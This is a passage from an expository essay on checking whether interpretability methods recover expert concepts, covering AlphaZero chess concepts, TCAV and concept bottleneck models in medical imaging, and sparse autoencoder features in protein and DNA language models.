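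Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But by the usual formula, no set of whole-number changes that fits the published counts gives a standard error below about 0.3, which would put the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is far from overwhelming. If a concept's score were as likely to fall as to rise, there would be about a 5 percent chance that at least 8 of the 10 scores that changed would rise.

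### What the grandmasters learned

If the improvement is real, it could have several causes. The study had no control group, so we don't know how much four grandmasters would improve after solving a dozen hard puzzles and seeing AlphaZero's answers to arbitrary positions. They might just learn to expect strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. That is a fair point, but these players solved only a quarter of the puzzles at first, so they evidently missed many such moves.

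The worry is more serious because machine students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than those trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The prototypes were apparently good general lessons in AlphaZero's style of play, and may have been for the grandmasters too. A better design would teach one concept to half of the players and a second concept to the other half, then test everyone on both. If people learn the specific concepts, each group should improve more on its own concept. This would take more than four players, and finding them would be difficult because the concepts may be too hard for anyone outside the world elite.

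At least one participant, Kramnik, had already studied hundreds of AlphaZero's games for the first project, which may have raised his starting score and left him less to learn.

A grandmaster's solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. In one position, AlphaZero played a pawn move that forces a draw, which one grandmaster called "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves also draw and give the opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's evaluation assumes a perfect opponent, so it gives no credit for those chances. Schut and colleagues also deliberately did not restrict the puzzles to positions with one clearly best move, because AlphaZero's estimates are noisy and the restriction would have favoured short-term tactics. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been as good as AlphaZero's.

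Agreement with AlphaZero is the right measure of whether a grandmaster has picked up its concept. The researchers made this measure stricter by rejecting correct moves when the player's written reasoning was wrong. But the published scores can't show whether the concept makes grandmasters better at chess. To test that, someone should check their moves with an independent engine and measure how much each one worsens the player's position.

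It also isn't clear what the grandmasters would have learned, even in the successful cases. One player went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on the concept with the tempting bishop move. Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using tactics and the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often while improving piece placement, which would also describe much of good chess. They concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles have in common.

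To work out what the concept meant, they drew a graph of links between the new concepts and human-labelled ones, and found that it was strongly linked to "space". But the graph contains 29 percent of all possible links, so a link alone is weak evidence of what a concept means. They also found that a machine student that learns one concept improves more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, which suggests that the links aren't arbitrary.

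The exchange worked without a shared description because both sides could use the puzzles. The researchers treated a puzzle as a position where a vector satisfied a list of inequalities, while the players saw a position with an idea in it and commented on pawns, weaknesses and attacking chances. The puzzles are a better example of a boundary object than most because we can say what each side took them to mean.

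### Why chess is an easy case

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check than science or medicine. Players have developed its theory for centuries, and much of it exists as formulas, opening encyclopedias and puzzles sorted by theme. These gave both teams labels for known concepts, which Schut's team could also compare with new ones. Unlike most other experts, grandmasters are also used to learning from puzzles without explanation.

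Above all, chess games have clear results, so researchers can settle a disagreement between an expert and a model in an afternoon, which they can't do in most fields. Two versions of a program can play a thousand games, and the Elo scale converts the results into a measure of strength that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. When AlphaZero and a grandmaster disagree about a move, a strong engine can analyse the position for hours or play it out many times.

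The two studies made surprisingly little use of this advantage when they tested concepts. The first measured how well probes reproduced a formula, and the second measured how often grandmasters reproduced AlphaZero's moves. Neither tested whether a grandmaster's own idea of king safety predicts the activations better than Stockfish's, or whether the four players made fewer or smaller mistakes in their games after the lesson. Both tests would be feasible in chess, though the second would need many more games than four grandmasters are likely to play for a study. Researchers studying a concept such as fear can't check it by playing out a game, so they have to rely much more on the people who supplied the labels.

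## Clinical signs in medical imaging models

Radiologists treat spiculation, a pattern of fine spikes radiating from the edge of a nodule, as a warning sign of cancer. A biopsy can determine whether the nodule is cancerous, but there is no such test for spiculation. A machine learning team that wants labels for it has to ask a radiologist.

*Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, an ethnography of a medical AI start-up by people who worked there, describes a conversation in which a team member ("Tim") asked a radiologist ("Don") how he sees spiculation. Don said he compares the nodule with others he has seen. When Tim asked whether he knew this from seeing or from reading, Don credited years of experience.

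Tim told his team they could detect nodules by the characteristics of their edges. "Radiologists have diagnostics in their head," he said, and he thought the team could get the same diagnostics from the images. The CEO took this to mean they would hire radiologists to annotate, and then build. Tim recommended consultants because he doubted the team would know what to do with a full-time radiologist.

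Don's knowledge is largely tacit, meaning he can use it but can't fully put it into words. A labelling guide could mention fine lines at the margin, but an annotator would still have to decide how fine and how many, which Don does by remembering other nodules. The start-up planned to buy what Collins and colleagues call a deliverable, for a concept that nobody could fully specify. This is one exchange at one company, and Tim's plan could still have worked, since a network trained on Don's labels learns from examples, like Don, and might pick up something he can't state. But nobody could check what it had learned against a written definition.

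### From doctors' signs to example sets

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a method that suits Don's answer, because it defines a concept by examples. They called it Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), and it became one of the standard ways to ask whether a medical model relies on a clinical sign. It has four steps:

1. Collect images that show the sign, and a comparison set of random images or images of other signs.
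2. Train a linear probe at one layer to separate the two sets, which gives a concept vector $v$.
3. Take images of one class, such as mild disease, and calculate whether the network's score for that class rises or falls when the activation moves slightly along $v$.
4. Report the share of images for which it rises.

If $h(a)$ is the network's score for the class, given the activation $a$, then the sensitivity for an image $x$ and the TCAV score for $N$ images are

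$$S(x) = \nabla h(a) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\#\{x : S(x) > 0\}}{N}$$

Suppose $v$ is (1,0) and the gradients for four images are (3,0), (0.2,1), (0.1,−3) and (−0.5,2). The sensitivities are then 3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the sign of each sensitivity counts, so the image with 0.1 contributes as much as the one with 3. To rule out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and drop the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

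One test of TCAV used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 to 4 on photographs of the retina by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and, in treated eyes, laser scars. The signs that doctors associate with level 4 had high TCAV scores for that level, and an irrelevant sign had a low score.

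The network departed from the clinical rule at level 1, where the sign HMA had a fairly high score even though it points to level 2. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1. The researchers concluded that TCAV could help experts find and fix a model's mistakes.

### What the mismatch could mean

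Kim and colleagues treat the mismatch as a model error, but the errors they cite in support don't quite fit. A high TCAV score means that more HMA raises the network's score for level 1. On its own, this would make the network classify level 2 eyes as level 1, the opposite of the mistake they observed. HMA may have raised the scores for both levels, but each TCAV score covers only one class.

The network's decision thresholds may also explain the high grades. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), which Kim and colleagues cite for the grading task, reports 56 disagreements of two or more levels between its model and a panel of specialists. The model's grade was higher in 53 of them. Krause and colleagues attribute this to thresholds they had set to miss as few cases as possible. If the TCAV network used similar thresholds, it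 would have graded too high regardless of how it used HMA.

A bad example set could also produce the mismatch. Kim and colleagues explain HMA only as "aneurysms", but eye researchers use similar abbreviations for haemorrhages and microaneurysms together. The classification table in *Sankara Nethralaya Diabetic Retinopathy Epidemiology and Molecular Genetic Study (SN--DREAMS III)* groups them as H/MA, and a grading form in the PhenX Toolkit appears to have a code for "MAs only" under the heading HMA. If the example set included eyes with only microaneurysms, a high score at level 1 would be correct, because microaneurysms define that level. Kim and colleagues don't say how they assembled the set.

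This kind of fault is easy to overlook. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) produced one by accident in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, while testing TCAV on classifiers whose training target they knew. One target was the blue-whitish veil, a hazy area over part of a skin lesion. Their automatic labeller gave the veil a score of at least 0.5 in only 41 of 33,126 images. As a result, their "high veil" and "low veil" groups differed only slightly in veil (by 0.33 standard deviations) but a lot in visible blood vessels (by 1.22).

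An audit that used generated images to vary the signs found that a classifier trained to separate these groups responded mostly to vessels and pigmentation. TCAV still identified the veil as the classifier's main concept, because its example set came from the same faulty labels. Rahman and colleagues then built 16 better controls, matching the images on the other signs. TCAV found the right sign in 11 of them, and the audit found it in all 16. Other networks supplied the labels in both rounds, so these results show only whether a method recovers those labels, which a dermatologist might still reject.

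Finally, the mismatch could reflect a real disagreement about the rule. Cleland (2023) compares the international scale with the British ones in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*. On the international scale, mild retinopathy means microaneurysms only, whereas the lowest grade of disease on the Scottish scale also allows haemorrhages. A network that treats a small haemorrhage as evidence for the mildest grade is therefore right on the Scottish scale but wrong on the international one.

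In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) applied TCAV to public retinal images. Microaneurysms ranked highest at level 1, consistent with the international scale. At level 2, the highest-ranked sign was a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors mainly associate with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard checked the images and found these vessels in several eyes graded level 2. The international scale requires the vessels to be "prominent" for level 3, so some of those eyes may have been graded correctly. An ophthalmologist could have identified which ones, but Storås and Sundgaard had not yet asked any for feedback.

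### When clinicians disagree about a sign

Krause and colleagues studied how much graders differ by having three retina specialists grade 1,958 images independently, then discuss each disagreement until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had found only 74 to 82 percent of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote had found 88 percent. A model that reproduced the majority vote perfectly would therefore miss about 12 percent of the cases that the same specialists recognised after discussion.

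Three general ophthalmologists also graded the images, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus 193 times. A specialist reviewed the causes:

| Cause | Share of the 193 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysms | 36% |
| Dust, lens marks and other artefacts | 20% |
| Microaneurysm or haemorrhage? | 16% |

If graders looked more carefully, they would find the missed microaneurysms and avoid much of the confusion with dust. The last row is a different kind of problem, because the graders saw the same red dot and put it in different categories. If the eye has no other signs of disease, whether it is graded mild or moderate depends on that choice. The HMA result also depends on this distinction.

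The specialists found that the official definitions didn't settle every case, so they agreed on more precise ones within the traditional scale. Afterwards they all said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice. Their consensus is probably the best label available, but it rests on a rule that three people spent a long time working out together, so it resembles Galison's pidgins more than a fact about the retina that anyone could look up.

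A probe trained on such a consensus label can be said to predict this panel's decisions under this panel's rule. It may not predict what another hospital means by "haemorrhage", and the consensus label can't be used to check this because it doesn't record which images were contentious. Keeping each reader's label would let researchers check whether the probe disagrees with the readers on images where they disagree with each other, which is forgivable, or on images they all found easy.

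Poor labels can also hide a concept that a network has. Krause and colleagues gave their model sharper images, in which a microaneurysm covers about seven pixels instead of one or less. When they scored the model against the consensus, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one) for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984. They saw little improvement against the majority vote, and if they had used only those labels, they might have concluded that the extra detail was useless.

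### Models that must use the expert's signs

TCAV looks for the expert's signs after training. A concept bottleneck model has them built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts,

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

where $g$ predicts the signs $\hat{c}$ from an image $x$, and $f$ predicts the diagnosis $\hat{y}$ from the signs alone. In their medical example, the images were knee X-rays, the signs were ten features that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the output was a standard grade of arthritis. One can train $f$ on the radiologists' own values, train it on the output of $g$, or train both parts together by minimising the error in the grade plus $\lambda$ times the error in the signs.

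The restriction cost nothing on this task. The typical error in the grade was 0.418 for the jointly trained model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The ordinary network also gave linear probes less to work with, since their typical error on the signs was 0.68, against 0.54 for the bottleneck. So a network can grade arthritis about as well as one built on the radiologists' signs without containing those signs in a form that a linear probe can read as accurately. (The radiologists' values are noisy too. *ClinNet* (2026) notes that readers vary notably in these grades, especially in early disease.)

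A doctor can change a bottleneck model's diagnosis by correcting the signs it detected. Storås and Sundgaard tried this with six signs of retinopathy. When they corrected the signs only in images that the model had misgraded, its average accuracy across the five grades rose from 56.0 to 69.4 percent. But a doctor who already knows which images are misgraded has little need for the model. When they corrected the signs across the whole test set, average accuracy rose only to 59.0 percent. The share of all images graded correctly fell from 55.0 to 54.0 percent, so the corrections must have turned some right grades into wrong ones.

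One possible reason is leakage. A bottleneck model usually passes on a score such as 0.7 for "bone spur", and the score can carry information unrelated to bone spurs. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their bottleneck had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image, so they should not have helped distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

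It worked because a score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for "4", and digits of similar shape lie at similar distances. The two scores together give a rough position for every digit. The concept part of this model was trained without the odd-or-even task, so training the parts separately doesn't prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding spare units for missing concepts and removing the correlations between units, but neither fully prevented it. Rounding the scores to yes or no isn't a complete solution either, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can also capture a lot about the data.

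*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model hid the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because it helped to predict "male". As that paper points out, concepts can be accurate and still leak, and performance doesn't suffer, so nobody has much reason to look. Researchers now measure leakage directly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed a score that the benchmark *CBM-Bench* (2026) calculates for each concept as

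$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}, y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I(\hat{c},y)$ is how much information the model's concept score carries about the diagnosis, $I(c,y)$ is how much the expert's label carries, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. If the expert's "bone spur" label removes 20 percent of the uncertainty and the model's "bone spur" score removes 35 percent, the leakage is 0.15.

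Some leakage may be worth accepting when the goal is an accurate diagnosis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing a model to work from the bottleneck alone can make its predictions substantially worse, which makes sense if the experts' list of signs is incomplete. But leakage can mislead a radiologist who reads "bone spur: 0.7" as a measure of bone spurs alone.

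### Auditing many concepts at once

Clinical variables tend to occur together, so an audit can easily conclude that a model uses one concept when it uses another that occurs alongside it. Probes and TCAV are prone to this error because they test one concept at a time. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) tests all the available concepts together, measuring how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome that the model predicts.

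ICON first finds the weighted combination of concepts and outcome that varies most strongly with some weighted combination of the activations, removes it, and looks for the next. Within each combination it ranks the variables by weight, and credits each one only with variation that the higher-ranked ones haven't explained. The results add up to a whole,

$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

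where $\text{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share credited to variable $k$ and $\sigma^2$ is the share that none of them explains.

For example, suppose that, when tested separately, sex explains 30 percent of a layer's variation and income explains 12 percent, but income adds only 1 percent once sex is known. ICON would attribute 30 percent to sex and 1 percent to income, leaving 69 percent unexplained. The large remainder is useful as a sign that the list of concepts may be missing something.

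ICON's rule attributes shared variation to the stronger variable. Rane and colleagues call this a convention, which they chose to reduce false alarms. As a result, ICON may miss a weaker concept that the model does use.

They first tested ICON on 90 small networks trained on artificial images, using a pool of 100 concepts of which only 15 could affect the networks. They scored each method's account of the concepts' importance from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers they examined, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. As irrelevant concepts became more correlated with relevant ones, the importance that linear probes assigned to them grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON assigned barely changed. At the final output, a standard regression method did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

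The next test used 24,536 skin images from the public ISIC 2019 collection. Rane and colleagues pasted a microscope-lens artefact, the nuisance attribute, into between 0 and 90 percent of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. As the networks came to rely on the artefact, ICON's estimate of its share of what the listed variables explained in the output rose from about 0 to 43 percent. They then audited the clean network, trained without the artefact, on images in which artefact and melanoma occurred together. ICON attributed less than 1 percent to the artefact in the last two layers, but the linear probe attributed up to 12 percent to it.

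Comparing layers explains the difference. The artefact was in the image, so it appeared in the early layers of both the clean network and one that had learned the shortcut. The clean network filtered it out before the output. A probe on an early layer would have decoded it well from either network.

Rane and colleagues also used 30 concepts, such as sex, income, blood pressure and scanner settings, to audit two networks trained on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. One network was 60.0 percent accurate at distinguishing frequent binge drinkers from people who never binge. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked drinking itself and several aspects of health highly too, so its results didn't show whether the network had detected signs of drinking in the brain scans. When the researchers retrained the network on data in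 which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 percent, not far above chance.

The other network estimated people's age to within 2.9 years on average. ICON attributed about 77 percent of the variation in its estimates to actual age and left about 22 percent unexplained. To compare the methods, Rane and colleagues took the five concepts other than age that each method ranked highest, and tested whether the estimate still tracked each concept after allowing for age and the other concepts on the list:

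| Concept | Probe score | ICON share | Did the estimate track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | 0.360 | 0.0% | No |
| Sex | 0.108 | 0.0% | No |
| Reaction time | 0.082 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Household income | 0.072 | 0.0% | No |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.072 | 0.1% | No |
| Frequency of drinking | 0.007 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Date of the scan | 0.001 | 0.4% | Yes |
| Position of the scanner table | 0.000 | 0.1% | No |

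Employment status, which the probe ranks highest, is easy to decode because retired people are old. Rane and colleagues stress that the three concepts with a "yes" are ICON's top three. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because ICON's scores for second to fifth place all round to 0.1 percent and blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold for a "yes" (p = 0.0065 against 0.00625). ICON's near-zero scores for employment, sex and income are a stronger result.

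ICON is still observational, and Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with targeted tests, as they did by retraining. It also uses the labels without checking them. This matters little for sex or the date of a scan, which nobody has to judge by eye. If the list included spiculation or haemorrhages, ICON would divide up the variation in the same way, but the results would depend on what the annotators had meant by those terms.

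### Clinicians as judges of a model's features

Few recent studies have asked clinicians whether a model's features mean what their names suggest. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a model for retrieving medical texts. For each of 30 features, they saw a passage and predicted on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages and had a correlation of 0.81 with the features' actual activity.

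This is a good design because the experts' predictions could be wrong. In all three mistakes, the experts predicted that a feature would be inactive on a passage where it was active, so their descriptions may have been too narrow. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary features.

The dermatology studies mostly relied on dermatologists' opinions. In *VL-MedGuide* (2025), three dermatologists reviewed 100 cases alongside the model's diagnoses and reasons, and gave high ratings for clarity, completeness and trust. In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three dermatologists each filled in questionnaires on six reports and found the model's measurements consistent with clinical intuition. Such ratings show that an explanation sounds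 right to a dermatologist, but not that the stated reasons influenced the model's diagnosis.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) shows that a plausible concept name can mislead. Its method attached phrases such as "irregular shape" and "surrounding redness" to parts of a skin-lesion classifier. A dermatologist would accept these as signs to look for, but most of the named concepts activated in a ring around the lesion and on the skin beside it, while dermatologists give most weight to the inside of the lesion. The paper reports this as a limitation.

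Other teams use a model to name the features. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) used Google's medical model MedGemma to name features found in chest X-rays, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) did the same for other medical images. This is practical for thousands of features, but, as with SigLIP, it means that one network defines the concepts for another.

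Rahman and colleagues describe an audit by DeGrave and colleagues that gave clinicians a more useful job. DeGrave's team generated altered versions of skin images that changed the predictions of five classifiers, and dermatologists judged how the images differed. They found that the classifiers used pigment patterns in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Nobody had to write a definition first, because the dermatologists compared one image with another, which is how Don said he recognises spiculation.

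## Protein databases as the definition of biological concepts

The labels for retinal images were sometimes wrong, and specialists disagreed about some of them. In protein biology, the bigger problem is that many labels don't exist yet. Biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of proteins do, and researchers who look inside protein models use those records as operational definitions of biological concepts. If a stretch of protein has no label, it may do nothing special, or nobody may have recorded its function yet.

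A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. A protein language model is trained on these strings much as BERT was trained on text. Developers hide some of the letters and train the model to predict them from the rest, without labels describing what any protein does. Evolution tends to preserve the amino acids that a protein needs, so a model that predicts well has probably learned patterns related to structure and function. ESM-2 is a widely used family of these models.

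Swiss-Prot is the curator-reviewed part of UniProt, a public protein database. An entry can mark the amino acids that bind a metal or take part in a chemical reaction. It can also mark short patterns called motifs and larger units called domains, which have their own structure or function.

### Matching features to annotations

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. Each layer's activation for an amino acid contains 320 numbers, which the autoencoder converted into 10,240 features. For each layer, they trained 20 autoencoders and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot, so the database influenced which features they kept as well as what they called them.

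They then matched features to concepts in four steps:

1. They turned the annotations of 50,000 proteins into a yes-or-no label for each amino acid, and kept the 433 concepts that were common enough to test.
2. They counted a feature as "on" when its activation passed a threshold, trying five thresholds and keeping the best.
3. They compared where the feature was on with where the annotation was.
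4. They accepted a match if the score was above 0.5 in one half of the proteins and again in the other half.

The score combines precision $P$, the share of "on" amino acids that have the annotation, with recall $R$, the share of annotated domains in which the feature is on at least once:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Counting recall by domain makes a big difference. One feature is on at just two positions in a type of domain called tyrosine recombinase, which is hundreds of amino acids long, and nowhere else, so its precision is 1. If recall were the share of annotated amino acids, it would be 0.011 and the score about 0.02. But the feature is on in all 45 of these domains in the test set, so its recall by domain is 1, and so is its score.

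This is a sensible adjustment, since one can recognise a domain by its two most distinctive amino acids. It also makes the rule lenient, because a feature that finds every domain needs a precision of just over one third to count as a match. Three features matched the label for a barrel-shaped structure in one family of bacterial receptors, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to that family, but the other two respond to barrels of this kind in general, so the label is narrower than what they detect.

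| Per layer, at most | Units | Matches | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Features of a model with shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the most convincing. Testing 10,240 features against 433 concepts requires more than 4 million comparisons, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that some features will match labels by chance when researchers test thousands of them. If chance explained the matches here, the shuffled model should have produced some too.

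The gap between features and neurons is smaller than it looks, because there are 32 times as many features. The matches equal about 25 percent of the feature count and 14 percent of the neuron count. Simon and Zou write that Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20 percent of features. The 25 percent may be higher because their method counts pairs of features and concepts, so a feature that matches two concepts may appear twice in the 2,548. The "neurons" here are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Even Linsefors expects heavy compression there, so the result has little bearing on the dispute about neurons.

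To test whether the model uses a feature, Simon and Zou steered it. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features respond to this pattern. Turning them up at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the steered position. This is good evidence for a simple pattern, but the hundred or so other concepts haven't been tested this way.

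### A correct feature that scores as an error

Feature 939 activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds a metal ion in certain enzymes. Every protein that strongly activates it has a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot except one, B2GFH1. The sequence around the active position in B2GFH1 closely resembles the annotated motifs in the other proteins, and Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for it in InterPro, a database of protein families and domains. The InterPro entry shows only that the motif is somewhere in the protein, but the resemblance supports the exact position. Together, they make it very likely that the feature correctly identified a motif missing from the Swiss-Prot annotations.

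The score nevertheless treats B2GFH1 as a false positive. Suppose that a feature is on at one amino acid in each of 20 proteins, and that all 20 really have a Nudix box:

| Motifs annotated in the database | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

One missing annotation lowers the score only slightly. In the last row, a perfect detector scores below 0.5 and is no longer labeled with the concept. A worse feature that was active only in the six annotated proteins would score 1.00, despite missing 14 real motifs. A feature therefore scores highest when it misses the same motifs that the database does.

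*RumiFold* (2026), which applies the same kind of analysis to a protein-folding model, acknowledges that a missing annotation counts as a negative and describes its label scores as lower bounds. This is right for missing annotations, but other errors raise the scores. Most of the labelled features in *RumiFold* detect a protein family or domain, and some of its labels apply to whole proteins. If nearly all members of a family bind zinc, a feature that recognises the family by something else could still match the label "zinc binding". Family membership is then a nuisance attribute, and probably a common one, since MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* reports that features in another study most often encoded protein family and certain functions.

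Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked why B2GFH1 had no annotation. They also asked whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have revealed the motif, and whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, already listed it. Their questions concern the feature's usefulness. It correctly identified the motif, but so did InterPro, and an older tool that needs less computation might have done so too.

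Simon and Zou write that apparent false positives "often" indicate missing annotations, but their examples don't support so general a claim. They give one other case that outside databases confirm, a missing domain annotation in a protein-cutting enzyme, and some suggested binding sites that they say need further validation. Their group later automated the search in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025), which compared features with more than 20 sources of annotation and found at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by their three-dimensional shape. B2GFH1 is therefore not an isolated case, but someone would have to check a random sample of apparent false positives to learn how often they indicate missing annotations.

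### What an unlabelled feature might be

Most features matched no label, some only because Simon and Zou left the relevant label out of the matching. Swiss-Prot marks the regions of a protein that cross a cell membrane and those that bind DNA, but they used neither field, so a feature that detected membrane-crossing regions perfectly would count as unlabelled.

Other features may reflect gaps in the databases. Curating motifs is slow because biologists have to find protein regions that share a function and then align them. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short motifs in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) contained only about 350 in 2025.

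Some features may be artefacts. The shuffled model had no features for biological concepts but hundreds that each matched a single type of amino acid. An autoencoder can evidently find such features in the input alone, so finding one in the real model doesn't show that the model learned anything.

The remaining possibility, that a feature represents biology nobody has named, attracts the most interest. Some features help predict a protein's properties but have no known function. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat these features as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms, which seems right.

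Having a language model describe features doesn't settle which kind each one is. Simon and Zou had Claude describe 1,200 features, then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. But Claude had the proteins' Swiss-Prot records both when it wrote the descriptions and when it made the predictions, and it predicted only the highest activation in each protein, so recognising the protein's family would often be enough to predict well. In Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, AI agents describe each of about 16,000 features of a newer model, ESMC, by relating it to protein databases. Some of these features may be artefacts, which is easy to forget when every feature has a description.

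An experiment to separate the possibilities could start with 100 unlabelled features, chosen at random so that nobody can pick the most promising ones:

1. Train the autoencoder again from different starting weights, and also on a shuffled model. Treat a feature as a likely artefact if it fails to return in the first case or turns up in the second.
2. Search all the major databases for the proteins in which the remaining features are on, by sequence and by predicted structure. If another source already names the function at that position, the feature reflects a gap.
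3. For what is left, have a biologist write down what each feature marks. Then have a laboratory replace the marked amino acids in some proteins, and in other copies replace amino acids that evolution has preserved equally well but that the feature ignores. The people measuring the proteins' activity shouldn't know which copies are which.

If only the first kind of replacement destroys the predicted activity, the feature corresponds to a real biological property that has no name. The comparison with equally preserved amino acids is essential because changing almost any preserved amino acid is likely to damage the protein. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the biologist might have predicted the wrong activity.

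Laboratory data have already helped test features that do have labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses experiments that measure what happens to a protein when biologists swap its amino acids one at a time. Proteins lost more function when a swap silenced a labelled feature at more positions. This connects the features with measurements made outside any database, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a harmful swap could silence many features at once.

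A phage study suggests that the second step would remove most of the candidates. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and biologists can't assign a function to about half of their genes. In *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, Lindsey examined about 600 phage proteins of unknown function, using ESM-2's activations without an autoencoder. About 90 had activations far from those of every protein with a known function and formed neat clusters, as one would expect of undiscovered families. But a search of all known proteins found near-identical matches for 94 percent of the 600. Of the 32 with no known relative, only 7 were among those 90, and none of the 32 had a new kind of fold.

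Even so, for 82 percent of the matched proteins, the match was itself "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical". Only about 10 percent of matches gave a specific function that the phage database had missed. The other proteins were already in the databases, but their function was still unknown, so an unlabelled protein is not necessarily a new one.

The most promising report of a discovery so far concerns TMEM65, a protein linked to mitochondrial disease. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido of Biohub says that an analysis based on ESMC's features showed that TMEM65 resembles proteins that carry ions across membranes, and that laboratory studies have since identified it as a sodium-calcium exchanger. He gives no dates for the analysis or the experiments, which matters because a prediction made beforehand would be much better evidence than a match found afterwards.

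### Checks on genome and cell models

The most informative check of a single feature outside proteins had a partly negative result. Evo 2 is a language model trained on DNA from many kinds of organism, and its developers reported a feature that detects prophages, which are phage DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes in which experts had marked 386 prophages.

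The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and 0.794 for the best conventional tool. The score isn't bad for a feature learned without labels, but "the prophage feature" is too generous a name for one that works in only some bacteria. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 was trained on too little DNA from certain groups of bacteria, or that it spreads the concept over several features.

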